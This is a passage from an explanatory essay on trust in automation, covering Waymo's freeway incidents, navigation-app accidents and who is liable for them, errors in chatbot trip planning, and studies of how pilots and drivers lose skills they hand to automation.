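In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

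Waymo says these incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have changed its crash record. An average over all miles can also hide poor performance in rare situations. A passenger could reasonably trust the cars in city traffic but distrust them near roadworks on a freeway, which Lee and See call specificity.

Automated cars also have trouble with school buses. CBT News reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of Waymo's fix for cars that broke the rules around the buses. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo had completed the fix. As it had with Tesla's recall, NHTSA was asking whether a software update that reached the cars had solved the problem.

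Public opinion of self-driving cars is much less favourable than Waymo's injury figures. In a February 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in one, and about six in ten said they were afraid to. Views may be becoming more favourable, since fewer Americans now tell Gallup that AI drives worse than people do. If Waymo's comparison is even roughly right, people who refuse its city rides and take a taxi with a human driver are taking a greater risk.

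A question about "self-driving" cars doesn't separate Waymo from a Tesla whose driver has to watch the road. Someone who has read about the Texas crash may have both in mind. Earlier surveys that Cicchino cites found that the public, and even some owners, overestimate what driver assistance can do. The same person could refuse a ride in a driverless taxi and then look at a phone while their own car steers.

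## How do navigation apps lead people into danger?

A bad instruction from a navigation app usually leads to nothing worse than a wrong turn, because the driver still steers the car and can see the road. But people have also followed directions into rivers, onto railway lines and along desert tracks that their cars could not handle. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) made the first systematic study of such incidents in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*. They built their own collection of incidents because the police departments and safety agencies they contacted had none.

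### What 158 news reports contain

Lin and colleagues searched a news database for English-language stories from 2010 onwards. After they removed opinion columns and repeat reports of the same event, 158 incidents remained. Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science classified each one by what happened and what part the technology played.

Crashes made up 57% of the incidents. In another 20%, people got stuck, often in remote country, and most of the rest were long detours. One group of skiers set out for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, and arrived in Plagne, 715 kilometres away. The incidents killed 52 people, two of them children, but more than half involved no death or serious injury.

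Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half, so not all of these people died because someone trusted bad directions. One driver killed a cyclist while "using the zoom-in function", and the route may have been good. Being more sceptical about the route would not prevent deaths like that one.

The researchers could identify a technical cause in 120 incidents.

| Technical cause | Incidents |
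|---|---|
| Missing or wrong facts about a road | 64 |
| Confusing instructions or display | 18 |
| Unsuitable or poorly explained route option | 18 |
| Wrong destination with a similar name | 8 |
| Address placed at the wrong point on the map | 7 |
| Missing or wrongly mapped features | 5 |

In the largest group, 53% of cases, the road was on the map but an essential fact about it was missing or wrong. In 30 cases this was a physical feature such as the road's surface or width, and in 17 it was the height of a bridge or tunnel. Lorries hit low bridges, and ordinary cars got stuck on dirt roads. Lin and colleagues suspect that map companies add roads faster than they add the details needed to route cars safely. They suggest leaving a road out until its surface and clearance are recorded. That would prevent some strandings, but people who live on unsurfaced roads would lose directions to their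 homes.

Confusing instructions could be just as dangerous. One woman died after following her device's instruction to take the first left at a roundabout. The first left was a motorway exit ramp, which she entered at night against the traffic.

Three drivers turned onto railway tracks that ran beside a road. Satellite positions are often wrong by several metres, so navigation software moves the car's symbol to the nearest road, a correction called map matching. The display can then show a car on the tracks as being on the road, and in the dark the driver may believe the display. Drivers still make this mistake, as Carscoops' *Mazda Driver Followed Her GPS Onto Train Tracks* (2026) reports.

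### What the news reports leave out

Journalists are more likely to cover a death than a minor accident, so the share of fatal incidents is probably too high. Some deaths will also be missing, because a driver who dies alone can't tell anyone what the app displayed. And 97% of the stories came from five English-speaking countries.

The same selection may explain why 57% of the crashes that Lin and colleagues found involved only one vehicle, compared with 15% of crashes in US police data. Navigation errors may well cause unusual crashes, but a reporter is also more likely to ask about the satnav when a lorry is wedged under a bridge than when one car runs into the back of another.

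Among incidents where the researchers could tell whether the driver was local, 78% involved drivers from outside the area. This doesn't show that each trip is riskier for visitors, because they also use navigation apps more. According to YouGov, 66% of Americans usually use turn-by-turn directions in unfamiliar areas, compared with 14% in their home area.

- If one trip in ten were in an unfamiliar area, about a third of app-guided trips would be there. The risk per guided trip would then be nearly seven times as high as at home.
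- If half of all trips were in unfamiliar areas, so would be more than 80% of guided trips, and visitors would run no extra risk.

Most people drive mainly where they live, so the first case is closer to reality and the extra risk is probably real.

Nobody can calculate an accident rate from the 158 incidents without knowing how many incidents went unreported and how many trips people took. The rate is probably very low. The BBC's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps* reports that Google Maps handles around 50 million searches a day in India, or about 18 billion a year. Ten reported deaths a year would be one per 1.8 billion searches. If newspapers missed 99 of every 100 deaths, the rate would still be one per 18 million. But this average understates the risk on the few roads where the map is dangerously wrong.

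### How a missing bridge becomes the fastest route

Philip Paxson drowned on the night of 30 September 2022 when his car went off a collapsed bridge into a creek in Hickory, North Carolina. His family says he was following Google Maps (*Google sued after man drove off collapsed bridge while following map directions*, Los Angeles Times, 2023). The bridge was on a private road and had worried neighbours since 2013, according to the local television station WCNC.

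To route a car safely over a bridge, an app needs data on where the road runs and whether a car can get through. The course of a road seldom changes, but a flood can close it overnight. If the family's account is right, Google's map still included the road nine years after the collapse but had no record of the closure.

Google detects many problems from the phones of other drivers. Many slow-moving phones suggest a traffic jam, but an absence of phones could mean either a collapsed bridge or a quiet lane at night. The company also takes reports of closures from governments and users. Staff check these against satellite images, street photographs and official notices, according to the BBC, but there may be no official notice for a private road.

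Searching for the fastest route can make a small gap in map data dangerous. Suppose a bridge is closed, and the route over it would normally take 6 minutes, while an open road takes 9. The search excludes the bridge if the map records the closure. Otherwise, it correctly returns the route with the lowest listed time and sends the driver to the closed bridge. Wrongly marking an open road as closed merely makes drivers miss a shortcut, but if a closed road is marked as open, the app may recommend it because it looks fast. A search for the fastest route therefore tends to select roads whose travel times are underestimated.

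The driver is the last safeguard, but at night may not see a hole in the road in time to stop. A driver who reacts in a second and a half and brakes hard on a dry road needs about 45 metres to stop from 60 km/h, and nearly 70 metres from 80 km/h. Dipped headlights light perhaps 50 or 60 metres of road, and a hole reflects no light. The bridge in Hickory had no barriers. Paxson relied on the road continuing, as drivers do on every road, so it seems wrong to call this over-reliance on an app.

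Three men died in similar circumstances in northern India on 24 November 2024. The Week's *PWD Google Maps officials booked in Bareilly bridge death case* (2024) reports that they were driving to a wedding when their car fell from an unfinished bridge near Bareilly. Floods had reportedly destroyed part of the bridge earlier that year. Local people avoided it, but the men came from elsewhere and there were no barriers or signs. ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident* (2024) reports that within days Google had removed the route and the road department had blocked off the bridge.

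Broken bridges are probably not typical of navigation accidents, though. Lin and colleagues traced only three incidents to a temporary blockage missing from the map, and two more to missing limits on a bridge. A car that falls into a river is much more likely to make international news than a lorry stuck in a narrow lane.

### When the road looks wrong

In other cases the driver had been warned. Late on 26 August 2025, a family of nine reached the flooded Banas river in Rajasthan, in north-western India. Lokmat Times' *Rajasthan* (2025) reports that police advised them not to cross because of the current. The driver then followed Google Maps to another crossing, where the damaged bridge trapped the car and the river swept it away. Rescuers saved five people, but two women and two girls were lost. *Rajasthan Tragedy* (Godha, 2025) reports that the crossing had been closed for three years.

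The driver seems to have taken the police warning as advice about one crossing, when the river itself was dangerous. An app could find a way around one unsafe crossing, but it could not account for a dangerous river without data on the water level. The map was also wrong about the bridge, but the driver had just spoken to the police, who were a better source of information.

People in unfamiliar places are especially likely to discount what they see. A woman who drove into a swamp told reporters that she didn't know the area, "so I just thought it was okay". Like Lee's plant operators, she seems to have followed the machine because she trusted it more than herself.

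Drivers can also mistake an odd-looking road for a clever shortcut. A British family who spent four days stranded on a muddy road in Australia had believed that their satnav was showing them a significant shortcut. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 routes use a rough track because it really is quicker, and 1 in 1,000 because the map has the wrong surface. Five out of six routes that use a rough track are then real shortcuts. But if a shortcut saves 20 minutes and getting stuck wastes a day, a driver who meets a rough track should turn round even though the route is probably sound, because carrying on saves an average of about 17 minutes and loses an average of four hours.

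Turning round is harder when other cars are taking the same route. *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026) reports that in November 2023 Google Maps offered people driving home from Las Vegas a shortcut that was a dirt track through the Mojave Desert. Google apologised, but a sheriff in Arizona warned drivers about the app again in the summer of 2026. A driver on such a track may take the car in front as evidence that the road is good. If both drivers are following the same app, the other car adds no evidence, just as the *Royal Majesty*'s second copy of the same position added none.

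Navigation apps can also lead drivers into danger on good roads during wildfires. During the Los Angeles fires of December 2017, police asked drivers not to use the apps, which were sending people into burning neighbourhoods. The streets there were empty because everyone else had fled, and the apps treated the light traffic as a sign of a fast route.

Some drivers choose the dangerous route themselves from a menu that doesn't explain the risk. A Canadian couple selected the "shortest" route through rural Nevada, which included a barely maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. Lin and colleagues recommend that devices warn users when a route may cross unsafe terrain, and that they account for the weather and the type of vehicle. A dirt road may be fine for an off-road vehicle in June but impassable for a family car after heavy rain.

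### Accurate maps of dangerous places

A route based on an accurate map can still be deadly in Rio de Janeiro, where armed gangs control parts of the city. These include some of the favelas, poor neighbourhoods that are home to about 1.5 million people. In December 2024 gunmen shot Gastón Burlon, an Argentine tourist who had reportedly been using GPS on a visit to the Christ the Redeemer statue (Star Tribune's *An Argentine tourist is shot in head in Rio*). He later died. Two weeks afterwards a Brazilian woman died when her Uber driver took a wrong turn on the way to a party.

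Daily Sabah's *Wrong turns lead into Rio de Janeiro’s deadly gang-run favelas* (2025) gives figures from Fogo Cruzado, a group that monitors gun violence. In 2024 gunmen shot 19 people who had entered favelas by accident, five of them fatally, the most since the group began counting in 2016. The figures include police officers and don't show how many of the 19 were following an app. The city's security secretary blames the rise on fiercer fighting between gangs, which would endanger lost drivers whether or not they used an app.

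The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists these shootings in its monitor of AI incidents. The computer-written explanation in OECD's *Fatal GPS Misdirection in Rio's Favelas* refers to the system's "malfunction or misrouting". That is misleading, because the route was open and fast and the software worked as its designers intended, but they had not included the risk of being shot in the design. An older case was closer to a malfunction. Regina Murmura and her husband were looking for Quintino Bocaiúva avenue, on the seafront in Niterói, but ended up in a street of the same name inside a favela, where gunmen killed her (IBTimes UK's *Brazil pensioner Regina Murmura killed after following SatNav into favela gunfire*).

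App companies can add warnings. Waze, Google's navigation app, introduced crime alerts in 25 areas of Rio before the 2016 Olympics, as Quartz's *Waze can now warn you about high-crime neighborhoods in cities* describes. Waze has since worked with a local service, Onde Tem Tiroteio, to show users safety reports from residents. Uber says it may block trip requests from some areas at certain times.

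In October 2025, a Brazilian Senate committee approved a bill on marking high-crime areas in navigation apps (Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1169, de 2025* (2025)). Public authorities would identify the areas, as Mourão (2025) explains in the committee's report. A separate bill, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 6679, de 2025* (2025), would permit alerts but not require them. It was waiting for a committee vote in May 2026.

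The main objection to a warning label is that it also affects the people who live in the marked area. IAB's *Parecer na Indicação nº 065/2025* (2026), an opinion from the Brazilian lawyers' institute, treats the first bill partly as a question of social discrimination. If drivers and delivery firms avoid a marked district, its residents lose services for the sake of visitors' safety. A permanent label would also be a false alarm on most days, and people who pass through daily would learn to ignore it. Short-lived alerts based on reports of shooting avoid much of this, but they depend on someone reporting the shooting in time.

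### Trips planned by chatbot

Ordinary map apps can get hikers into trouble because a route that looks short on a road map may cross a cliff. Futurism reports that experts have warned such apps could lead walkers onto "potentially fatal" trails. Some people now also plan walks with chatbots. In May 2025, volunteers from Lions Bay, near Vancouver, rescued two hikers who had planned their route with ChatGPT and Google Maps and reached snow that their shoes were unsuitable for. Because the hikers used both tools, it is unclear which contributed more to the problem. In Japan, a couple asked ChatGPT when a mountain cable car closed, then watched the sunset from the summit of Mount Misen and found that the last car had already left.

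Chatbot errors differ from map errors in ways that affect how people can check them. In most of the errors Lin and colleagues collected, the road was real but a fact about it was missing. A language model generates answers from patterns in text, so it can also describe a trail that does not exist or give one mountain's opening hours for another. One correction to a map fixes an error for every user, but a chatbot can give two hikers different answers to the same question, so there may be no single entry to correct. A map app also tracks the user's position and recalculates after a missed turn, while a written itinerary stays the same when the weather changes.

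In 2024 Jian Xie and colleagues gave language models 1,225 travel requests, each with requirements such as a budget. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, produced a plan that met every requirement only 0.6% of the time. Models have improved so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to current assistants. The test also measured budgets and bookings rather than whether a path was under snow. Newer assistants can look up maps and official pages before they answer, which should prevent many invented places. But an assistant that takes its route from a map that omits a closure will repeat the mistake, and a hiker who checks the route against the same map won't discover it.

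### Who is responsible for bad directions?

After the deaths near Bareilly, police opened a culpable homicide case against four road engineers and an unnamed Google Maps official. Paxson's family sued Google and the owners of the private road (Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners*, 2023). Neither case seems to have produced a public verdict.

A court did decide an earlier American lawsuit, dismissing Lauren Rosenberg's claim against Google in 2011. A driver had hit her as she walked along a road in Utah on a route from Google Maps, and the court held that Google had no duty to warn her of the danger. But the danger of walking beside fast traffic was visible, unlike a missing bridge at night, and nobody had warned Google about that route.

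Schoenbaum of the Associated Press reports that a Hickory resident used Google Maps' "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to report that it was sending drivers over the collapsed bridge. Two months later, Google emailed to confirm that it had received the report and was reviewing it. The lawsuit claims that the company did nothing more. Paxson died almost two years after that email. Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

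Defenders of the companies point to the terms of service, which tell users to apply their own judgement because conditions may differ from the map. Ashish Nair, a former Google Maps employee who founded a mapping company, told the BBC that apps therefore can't be held responsible. He added that no company can keep up with every change to every road. The second argument is stronger, because drivers can use their judgement about a flooded road in daylight but not about a hazard they can't see.

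Experts in Outlook Business' *Google Maps' Wrong Direction in UP Accident Triggers Accountability Debate* say the government is primarily responsible for blocking off unfinished roads and warning drivers. Barriers also protect people who have no app or whose app is out of date. Road authorities learn of closures first, but they may have no easy way to tell map companies. According to Nair, Singapore has a system for logging road changes, which map companies can use, and India does not.

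An app company can still be at fault once someone has warned it of a danger. Indian lawyers disagree about liability, but Saima Khan, an advocate, told the BBC that the law protects platforms that only pass on other people's information. She thinks a company might still be negligent if it received correct information in time and failed to act. American courts have sometimes been stricter with makers of aeronautical charts. In 1981 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that a misleading landing chart was a defective product. A pilot landing in cloud has to rely on the chart, much as a driver approaching an unlit gap in the road has to rely on the app.

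Checking reports costs money, and Google receives millions of them. Nair says the company gives priority to reports about heavy traffic and reports from authorities. This helps the most drivers, but it puts a report of a broken bridge on a quiet private road near the back of the queue. Google could instead stop routing cars over a reportedly collapsed bridge until somebody has checked it. If this delayed 20 drivers a day by five minutes each for two weeks, they would lose about 23 hours in total, worth some $470 at $20 an hour. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the precaution is worthwhile when it has more than about a 1 in 21,000 chance of saving a life.

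People could abuse such a rule by reporting false closures to keep traffic off their street. The company could reduce the harm by limiting the rule to reports of mortal danger on roads with an easy alternative, and by ignoring users who had lied before. The rule would be less suitable for a village's only road to a hospital.

### Do the apps prevent more harm than they cause?

Navigation apps also warn drivers about crashes, roadworks and closures. In India, Google lets drivers report an incident with a few taps and confirm other people's reports with a single tap. This works best on busy roads, where several people soon pass the same hazard, but it can fail even there. In July 2026, some apps were still directing drivers onto a closed street in the Pittsburgh area, according to WPXI's *Some GPS programs guiding drivers to closed Commercial Street* (2026), although construction crews were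 at work and drivers had detours to follow.

Lin and colleagues think navigation technology has probably saved many lives by guiding people to emergency services and keeping them from getting lost. As with autopilots, nobody counts the accidents avoided, so there is no figure to compare with the 52 deaths.

Even a small reduction in road deaths could outweigh the deaths linked to navigation devices. About 240,000 people died on American roads between 2010 and 2016, roughly the period that Lin and colleagues covered. If the true number of deaths linked to the devices were 20 times the number Lin and colleagues found, it would be about 1,040. If the devices prevented one road death in 200 in the United States alone, for instance by sparing drivers late swerves and the need to read a map at the wheel, they would have saved about 1,200 people. Whether they did is unknown.

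Paper maps can also be out of date. One printed before 2013 would have shown the bridge in Hickory, and a neighbour's report could not have corrected it. But a stranger with a paper map would more likely have stayed on the main road, and no app would have suggested the bridge to save a few minutes.

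## Do people lose the skills they hand over?

Drivers who follow a navigation app everywhere may get worse at finding their own way, and pilots who leave the autopilot on may get worse at flying by hand. Bainbridge expected the same of plant operators who lost their daily practice. This worry combines three claims: the skill declines, automation causes the decline, and the decline makes accidents more likely. People often treat evidence for the first as proof of all three, but a skill can fade for other reasons, and someone who loses it may never need it.

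### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and directs the aircraft along it.

The pilots flew some stretches on autopilot and others by hand, both with and without the flight director's guidance. Only two of them said they ever practised without an autopilot or flight director. The researchers also took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, something none of them practised. Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the system that identifies instrument faults, then introduced three.

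| Task | Pilots who failed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Stay on the glide path by hand, without the flight director | 2 |
| Fly to a radio beacon | 1 |
| Set the final approach course printed on the chart | 4 |
| Recognise the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 |
| Diagnose a faulty altimeter | 3 |
| Diagnose a faulty heading indicator | 7 |

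Most pilots remembered how to use the beacons but lost track of where they were and what came next. Four read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error.

Pilots noticed almost every instrument fault, but often didn't compare the faulty instrument with the working ones beside it. The five pilots who never checked the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, as happened at the start of the Air France 447 accident, 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

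They also made errors when flying by hand. While climbing away from an abandoned landing, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets by more than 10 knots in one of the two hand-flying conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. The published table and text are inconsistent about which condition was worse. In calmer phases of flight, they made few serious errors.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't measure a decline directly, but they describe an older experiment that did. In that experiment, reported in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped all practice for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand control held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated. Together, the two studies are good evidence that thinking skills fade faster than hand skills, but they don't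 show how much of the 747 pilots' difficulty came from automation.

### Recent practice counts for more than experience

In the Cranfield University doctoral thesis *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) had an examiner judge airline pilots on a difficult hand-flown task. A significant proportion flew poorly. Their performance depended on how much they had recently flown by hand, not on their longer-term manual flying experience. Recent practice particularly affected how well they controlled airspeed.

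*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 57 pilots from a major European airline. The researchers chose almost all of them at random, because highly skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer. In the simulator, the autopilot failed during the approach, and the pilots had to land by hand without a flight director.

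The 27 long-haul captains had about 15,000 flying hours each but had averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous month. The 30 short-haul first officers had about 3,400 hours each and had averaged 16.6 landings. Seven captains and two first officers flew outside the limits for keeping a licence. If the groups were equally skilled, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 20. But the captains' typical deviations were also more than twice as large, which would be much less likely to happen by chance.

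The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. Their last simulator sessions had concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers had practised flying by hand. *Flying the Needles* (2016) addresses part of this problem with a similar test of 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, including long-haul first officers and short-haul captains. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted performance best, and recent practice mattered more than total experience or the time since flight school. Age and rank therefore don't explain the result, although the difference between the aircraft might explain some of it.

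### Is automation the cause?

None of these results shows that the autopilot is the main reason long-haul pilots lack practice. A long-haul captain who flew every landing by hand would still make only three or four a month. The short-haul first officers flew well even though their aircraft had much the same automation.

A 1995 experiment by Veillette, which Haslbeck and colleagues describe, comes closer to isolating the effect of automation. Airline pilots who were used to automated aircraft strayed further from the ideal path when flying by hand than pilots who were not. But airlines don't usually assign pilots to aircraft at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

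Airlines also influence how often pilots switch the autopilot off. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear the airline's flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes. If so, part of the lack of practice comes from the airline's own rules, which it could change without changing the aircraft. Halldale also reports that 30% of pilots at one large airline used the rudder excessively after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. These pilots may have lost a skill, but a fault this common could equally come from how the airline first trained them.

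For thinking skills, Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots let their minds wander when a computer does the navigating. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76).

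Casner and colleagues propose that pilots who stop following the computer's work gradually forget how to do it themselves. This is plausible, but the researchers measured mind-wandering and errors in the same sessions. The same correlations would appear if easily distracted pilots made more mistakes that day without having lost any skill.

### Pilots who learn with automation from the start

Casner and colleagues warn that pilots keep their hand-flying skills only if they learned them well initially. Newer pilots may use automation before they have practiced much without it. *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation* (Bender and Hayden, 2025) draws on interviews with seven trainees and four instructors, all men between 19 and 27 and mostly from one American university.

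The instructors complained that students relied on automation too much and overestimated how well they understood it. But the instructors also said they concentrated on hand-flying and taught students to use automation only in straight and level flight. Training in automation was less consistent, and the instructors disagreed about how many hours to spend on it. The trainees felt ready to fly by hand when necessary, and six of the seven said they would disconnect the automation if it gave them trouble.

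Bender and Hayden didn't test anyone's flying, and pilots' confidence is a poor guide to their ability. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for a US airline licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, Gillen's pilots also rated their skills more highly than their flying justified. A pilot who has become rusty without noticing may be too confident about disconnecting a working autopilot. The trainees' plan to switch off the automation when it gives trouble is therefore safe only if they can fly well without it.

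### Does the loss cause crashes?

Ebbatson begins with an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in England. The crew chose to fly the approach by hand in good weather. They forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend. They switched the flight director off and continued, but the pilot could not hold a stable path or speed, and the tail struck the runway. Investigators named inadequate hand-flying as a significant factor, and Ebbatson found many similar cases in British reports.

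These cases show that poor hand-flying can damage an aircraft, but not that it has become more common. The A321 crew were practising hand-flying in good weather, as critics of automation recommend. Air France 447 is a doubtful example of a lost skill because neither copilot had practised hand-flying at high altitude, so they may never have had the skill.

Fatal accident rates have fallen over the decades as pilots handed more of the flying to computers, but pilots' skills could still have declined badly. Suppose pilots who land by hand every time crash once in a million landings. If an autopilot then reduces hand-flying to one landing in 10,000, but pilots become 100 times as likely to crash when they land by hand, crashes from poor hand-flying still fall to one in 100 million landings. Investigators could also correctly conclude that better-practised pilots could have prevented 99% of the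 remaining crashes.

More hand-flying doesn't automatically mean fewer accidents, because practice has its own risks. If pilots in this example had to land by hand one time in 20 to stay sharp, and each practice landing were as dangerous as an ordinary hand-flown one, practice would cause about five times as many crashes as it prevented. Real practice is safer, because crews can choose good weather and do much of it in a simulator.

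### Learning less about a route

Researchers studying navigation need to distinguish failing to learn a particular place from losing the ability to learn places. A driver who follows an app through a new town may learn little about that town and still be able to learn the next one well without help. Passengers often don't learn a route either, but that doesn't mean they have lost their sense of direction.

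In 2008 Toru Ishikawa and colleagues published an experiment in which people walked six routes. One group used a GPS device, another used maps, and a third had first walked each route with a guide. At each destination, participants pointed back towards the start and drew the route. The GPS group did worse than the guided group, and also stopped more often and travelled further than either of the other groups.

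Later experiments have had mixed results. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies, including six experiments that compared what people learned about a place with and without GPS. GPS users learned less in two, more in two and about the same in two. Differences between the comparison groups may explain some of this variation. In one experiment that favoured GPS, the other group had to ask people for directions.

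In 2012, Stefan Münzer and colleagues found that people who followed turn-by-turn directions made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or compass, but learned less about the area's layout. That trade-off seems reasonable for someone who will never return, but poor for someone who has just moved there.

### Does a lifetime of GPS weaken spatial memory?

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) looked for a lasting effect of GPS use on spatial memory. They estimated the lifetime hours of GPS use for 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, then tested the drivers in two virtual mazes without GPS.

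In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, and landmarks such as pyramids and mountains surrounded the maze. Participants saw two neighbouring paths at a time and had to learn which one hid an object. They could memorise a response, such as "go left when I see the pyramids", or learn where the path lay among the landmarks. The researchers then paired the paths differently, so going left could now be wrong, but people who had learned the layout could still find the object. In the other maze, participants had to remember which paths they had already visited, and afterwards drew a map.

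Drivers with more lifetime GPS use noticed fewer landmarks, drew poorer maps and relied less on the layout. These effects were small, with significant correlations between −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS use accounted for about 4% to 7% of the differences between people. Dahmani and Bohbot also measured how much people relied on GPS and how dependent they felt. Of the 33 correlations between GPS habits and maze results, nine were significant, and all nine linked stronger GPS habits to worse results. Chance alone would produce one or two significant correlations on average, so the association is probably real.

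About three years later, the researchers invited everyone back for an unplanned follow-up test, and 13 people came. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more in map drawing (a correlation of −0.52) and on the second trial with the rearranged paths (−0.68). With so few people, these figures are very imprecise. The uncertainty range for the −0.68 correlation runs from −0.91, which is almost perfect, to −0.10, which is negligible.

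Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use probably caused the decline. They reason that if poor navigators simply used GPS more, heavy users would have rated their own sense of direction lower, and they did not. But these ratings were a bad measure of ability in this study. They were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse on the rearranged paths. Poor navigators who don't know they are poor may still use GPS more, because their trips without it go badly. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions and want a larger study.

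A much larger study of older people found almost the opposite pattern. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, surveyed and tested 895 drivers aged 65 or over. More frequent satnav users rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests of orientation and memory. This may mean that low confidence leads people to use satnav. It may also mean that people who learned to navigate before satnav existed have kept the skill, in which case the result is less reassuring about people who grew up with it.

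Miola and colleagues' pooled results are consistent with a small negative association. GPS use had a correlation of −0.18 with knowledge of an environment and −0.25 with self-rated sense of direction. All five studies that compared people's existing GPS habits with their knowledge of a place found a negative relationship, while the six experiments were evenly divided. The most consistent evidence against GPS therefore comes from studies of existing habits, which are less able than experiments to show cause. The correlation between GPS use and wayfinding was 0.07 and not significant, but most of those experiments tested people while they were using the device, so they can't show how well people find their way without it.

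Only two of the 23 studies, including Dahmani and Bohbot's, followed people over time. In the other, *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses* (Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues, 2018), 17 people were asked to navigate with GPS glasses for three months, while 16 others walked without GPS. The glasses had no significant effect on how well people later found their way without a map. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the average participant used the GPS for only 33 hours, so the study could have missed a slow decline.

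### Claims about the brain

Fajnerová and colleagues also scanned their participants' brains. Some connections between the hippocampus, which is important for spatial memory, and other regions weakened in the GPS group and strengthened in the other group. The researchers call this result exploratory because they tested more than 120 connections and would expect about six to change by chance, though they found 16 that did. The participants navigated as well as before.

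Earlier studies suggested that years of driving a London taxi enlarge part of the hippocampus, which led to speculation that GPS might shrink it. Dahmani and Bohbot did not scan anyone, so their study can't support that idea directly. *Newly trained navigation and verbal memory skills in humans elicit changes* reports an attempt to produce structural change through practice. People randomly assigned to navigation training spent ten two-hour sessions finding their way around a virtual city. The training changed how brain networks behaved during the task, but not the brain's structure. Twenty hours is short compared with a taxi driver's career, so this doesn't rule out slow change, but nobody has yet shown that following an app shrinks a healthy person's hippocampus.

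Topete, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *How is GPS used?* that researchers know even less about how people use GPS than about how much they use it. Someone who studies the whole route before leaving may learn a good deal, while someone who waits for each instruction may learn almost nothing, even if both use GPS for the same number of hours.

### When losing a skill matters

For most drivers, a weaker sense of direction does little harm. If an app fails on one trip in 200 and the driver then loses half an hour, the average loss is nine seconds a trip. Spending a minute of each trip on practice would take more time than it saved. The driver can also stop, read a sign or ask someone, but a pilot can't stop when the autopilot fails, and sometimes the two people in the cockpit are the only backup.

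Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of Inuit travellers, who traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrifts and the sky. A GPS device shows the direct route, which may be unsafe. If the device breaks in the far north, a traveller who can't navigate without it may die, while a driver in Montreal with the same loss of skill would lose a few minutes.

Some skills are also necessary while the automation is still running. Airline crews are supposed to roughly calculate where to begin their descent and compare the result with the computer's answer. A pilot who can no longer do this may not notice that the computer is wrong. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know which way the destination lies may not notice a wrong route. Rusty hand-flying does no harm until someone has to fly by hand, but losing the thinking skills makes failures harder to detect, so Casner and colleagues' results are more worrying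 than the captains' untidy landings.

Defenders of automation reply that it frees people to do something more useful, and there is some evidence for this. The 747 pilots kept their minds on the flight 80% of the time even when the autopilot was on. In an experiment that Miola and colleagues include, people made fewer driving errors with GPS than with printed directions. Among the weaker navigators in Morrissey and colleagues' study, those who used satnav drove about 6,400 miles a year, compared with 5,000 for those who did not. People who drive more also have more reason to use satnav, so satnav may not be the cause of the extra driving. But if it does keep some older people driving to see their friends, that benefit would outweigh a slightly poorer memory for routes.

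Pilots also learn new skills, such as programming the computer, checking what they have entered and deciding when to use it. Bender and Hayden's instructors judge students on all of these. On an ordinary flight, these skills are probably more useful than skill with radio beacons, which few airline pilots will need. However, the 747 pilots had thousands of hours of experience with flight management computers and still followed a faulty altimeter when a good one was in view.

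## Are recommended songs and routes chosen for the user's benefit?

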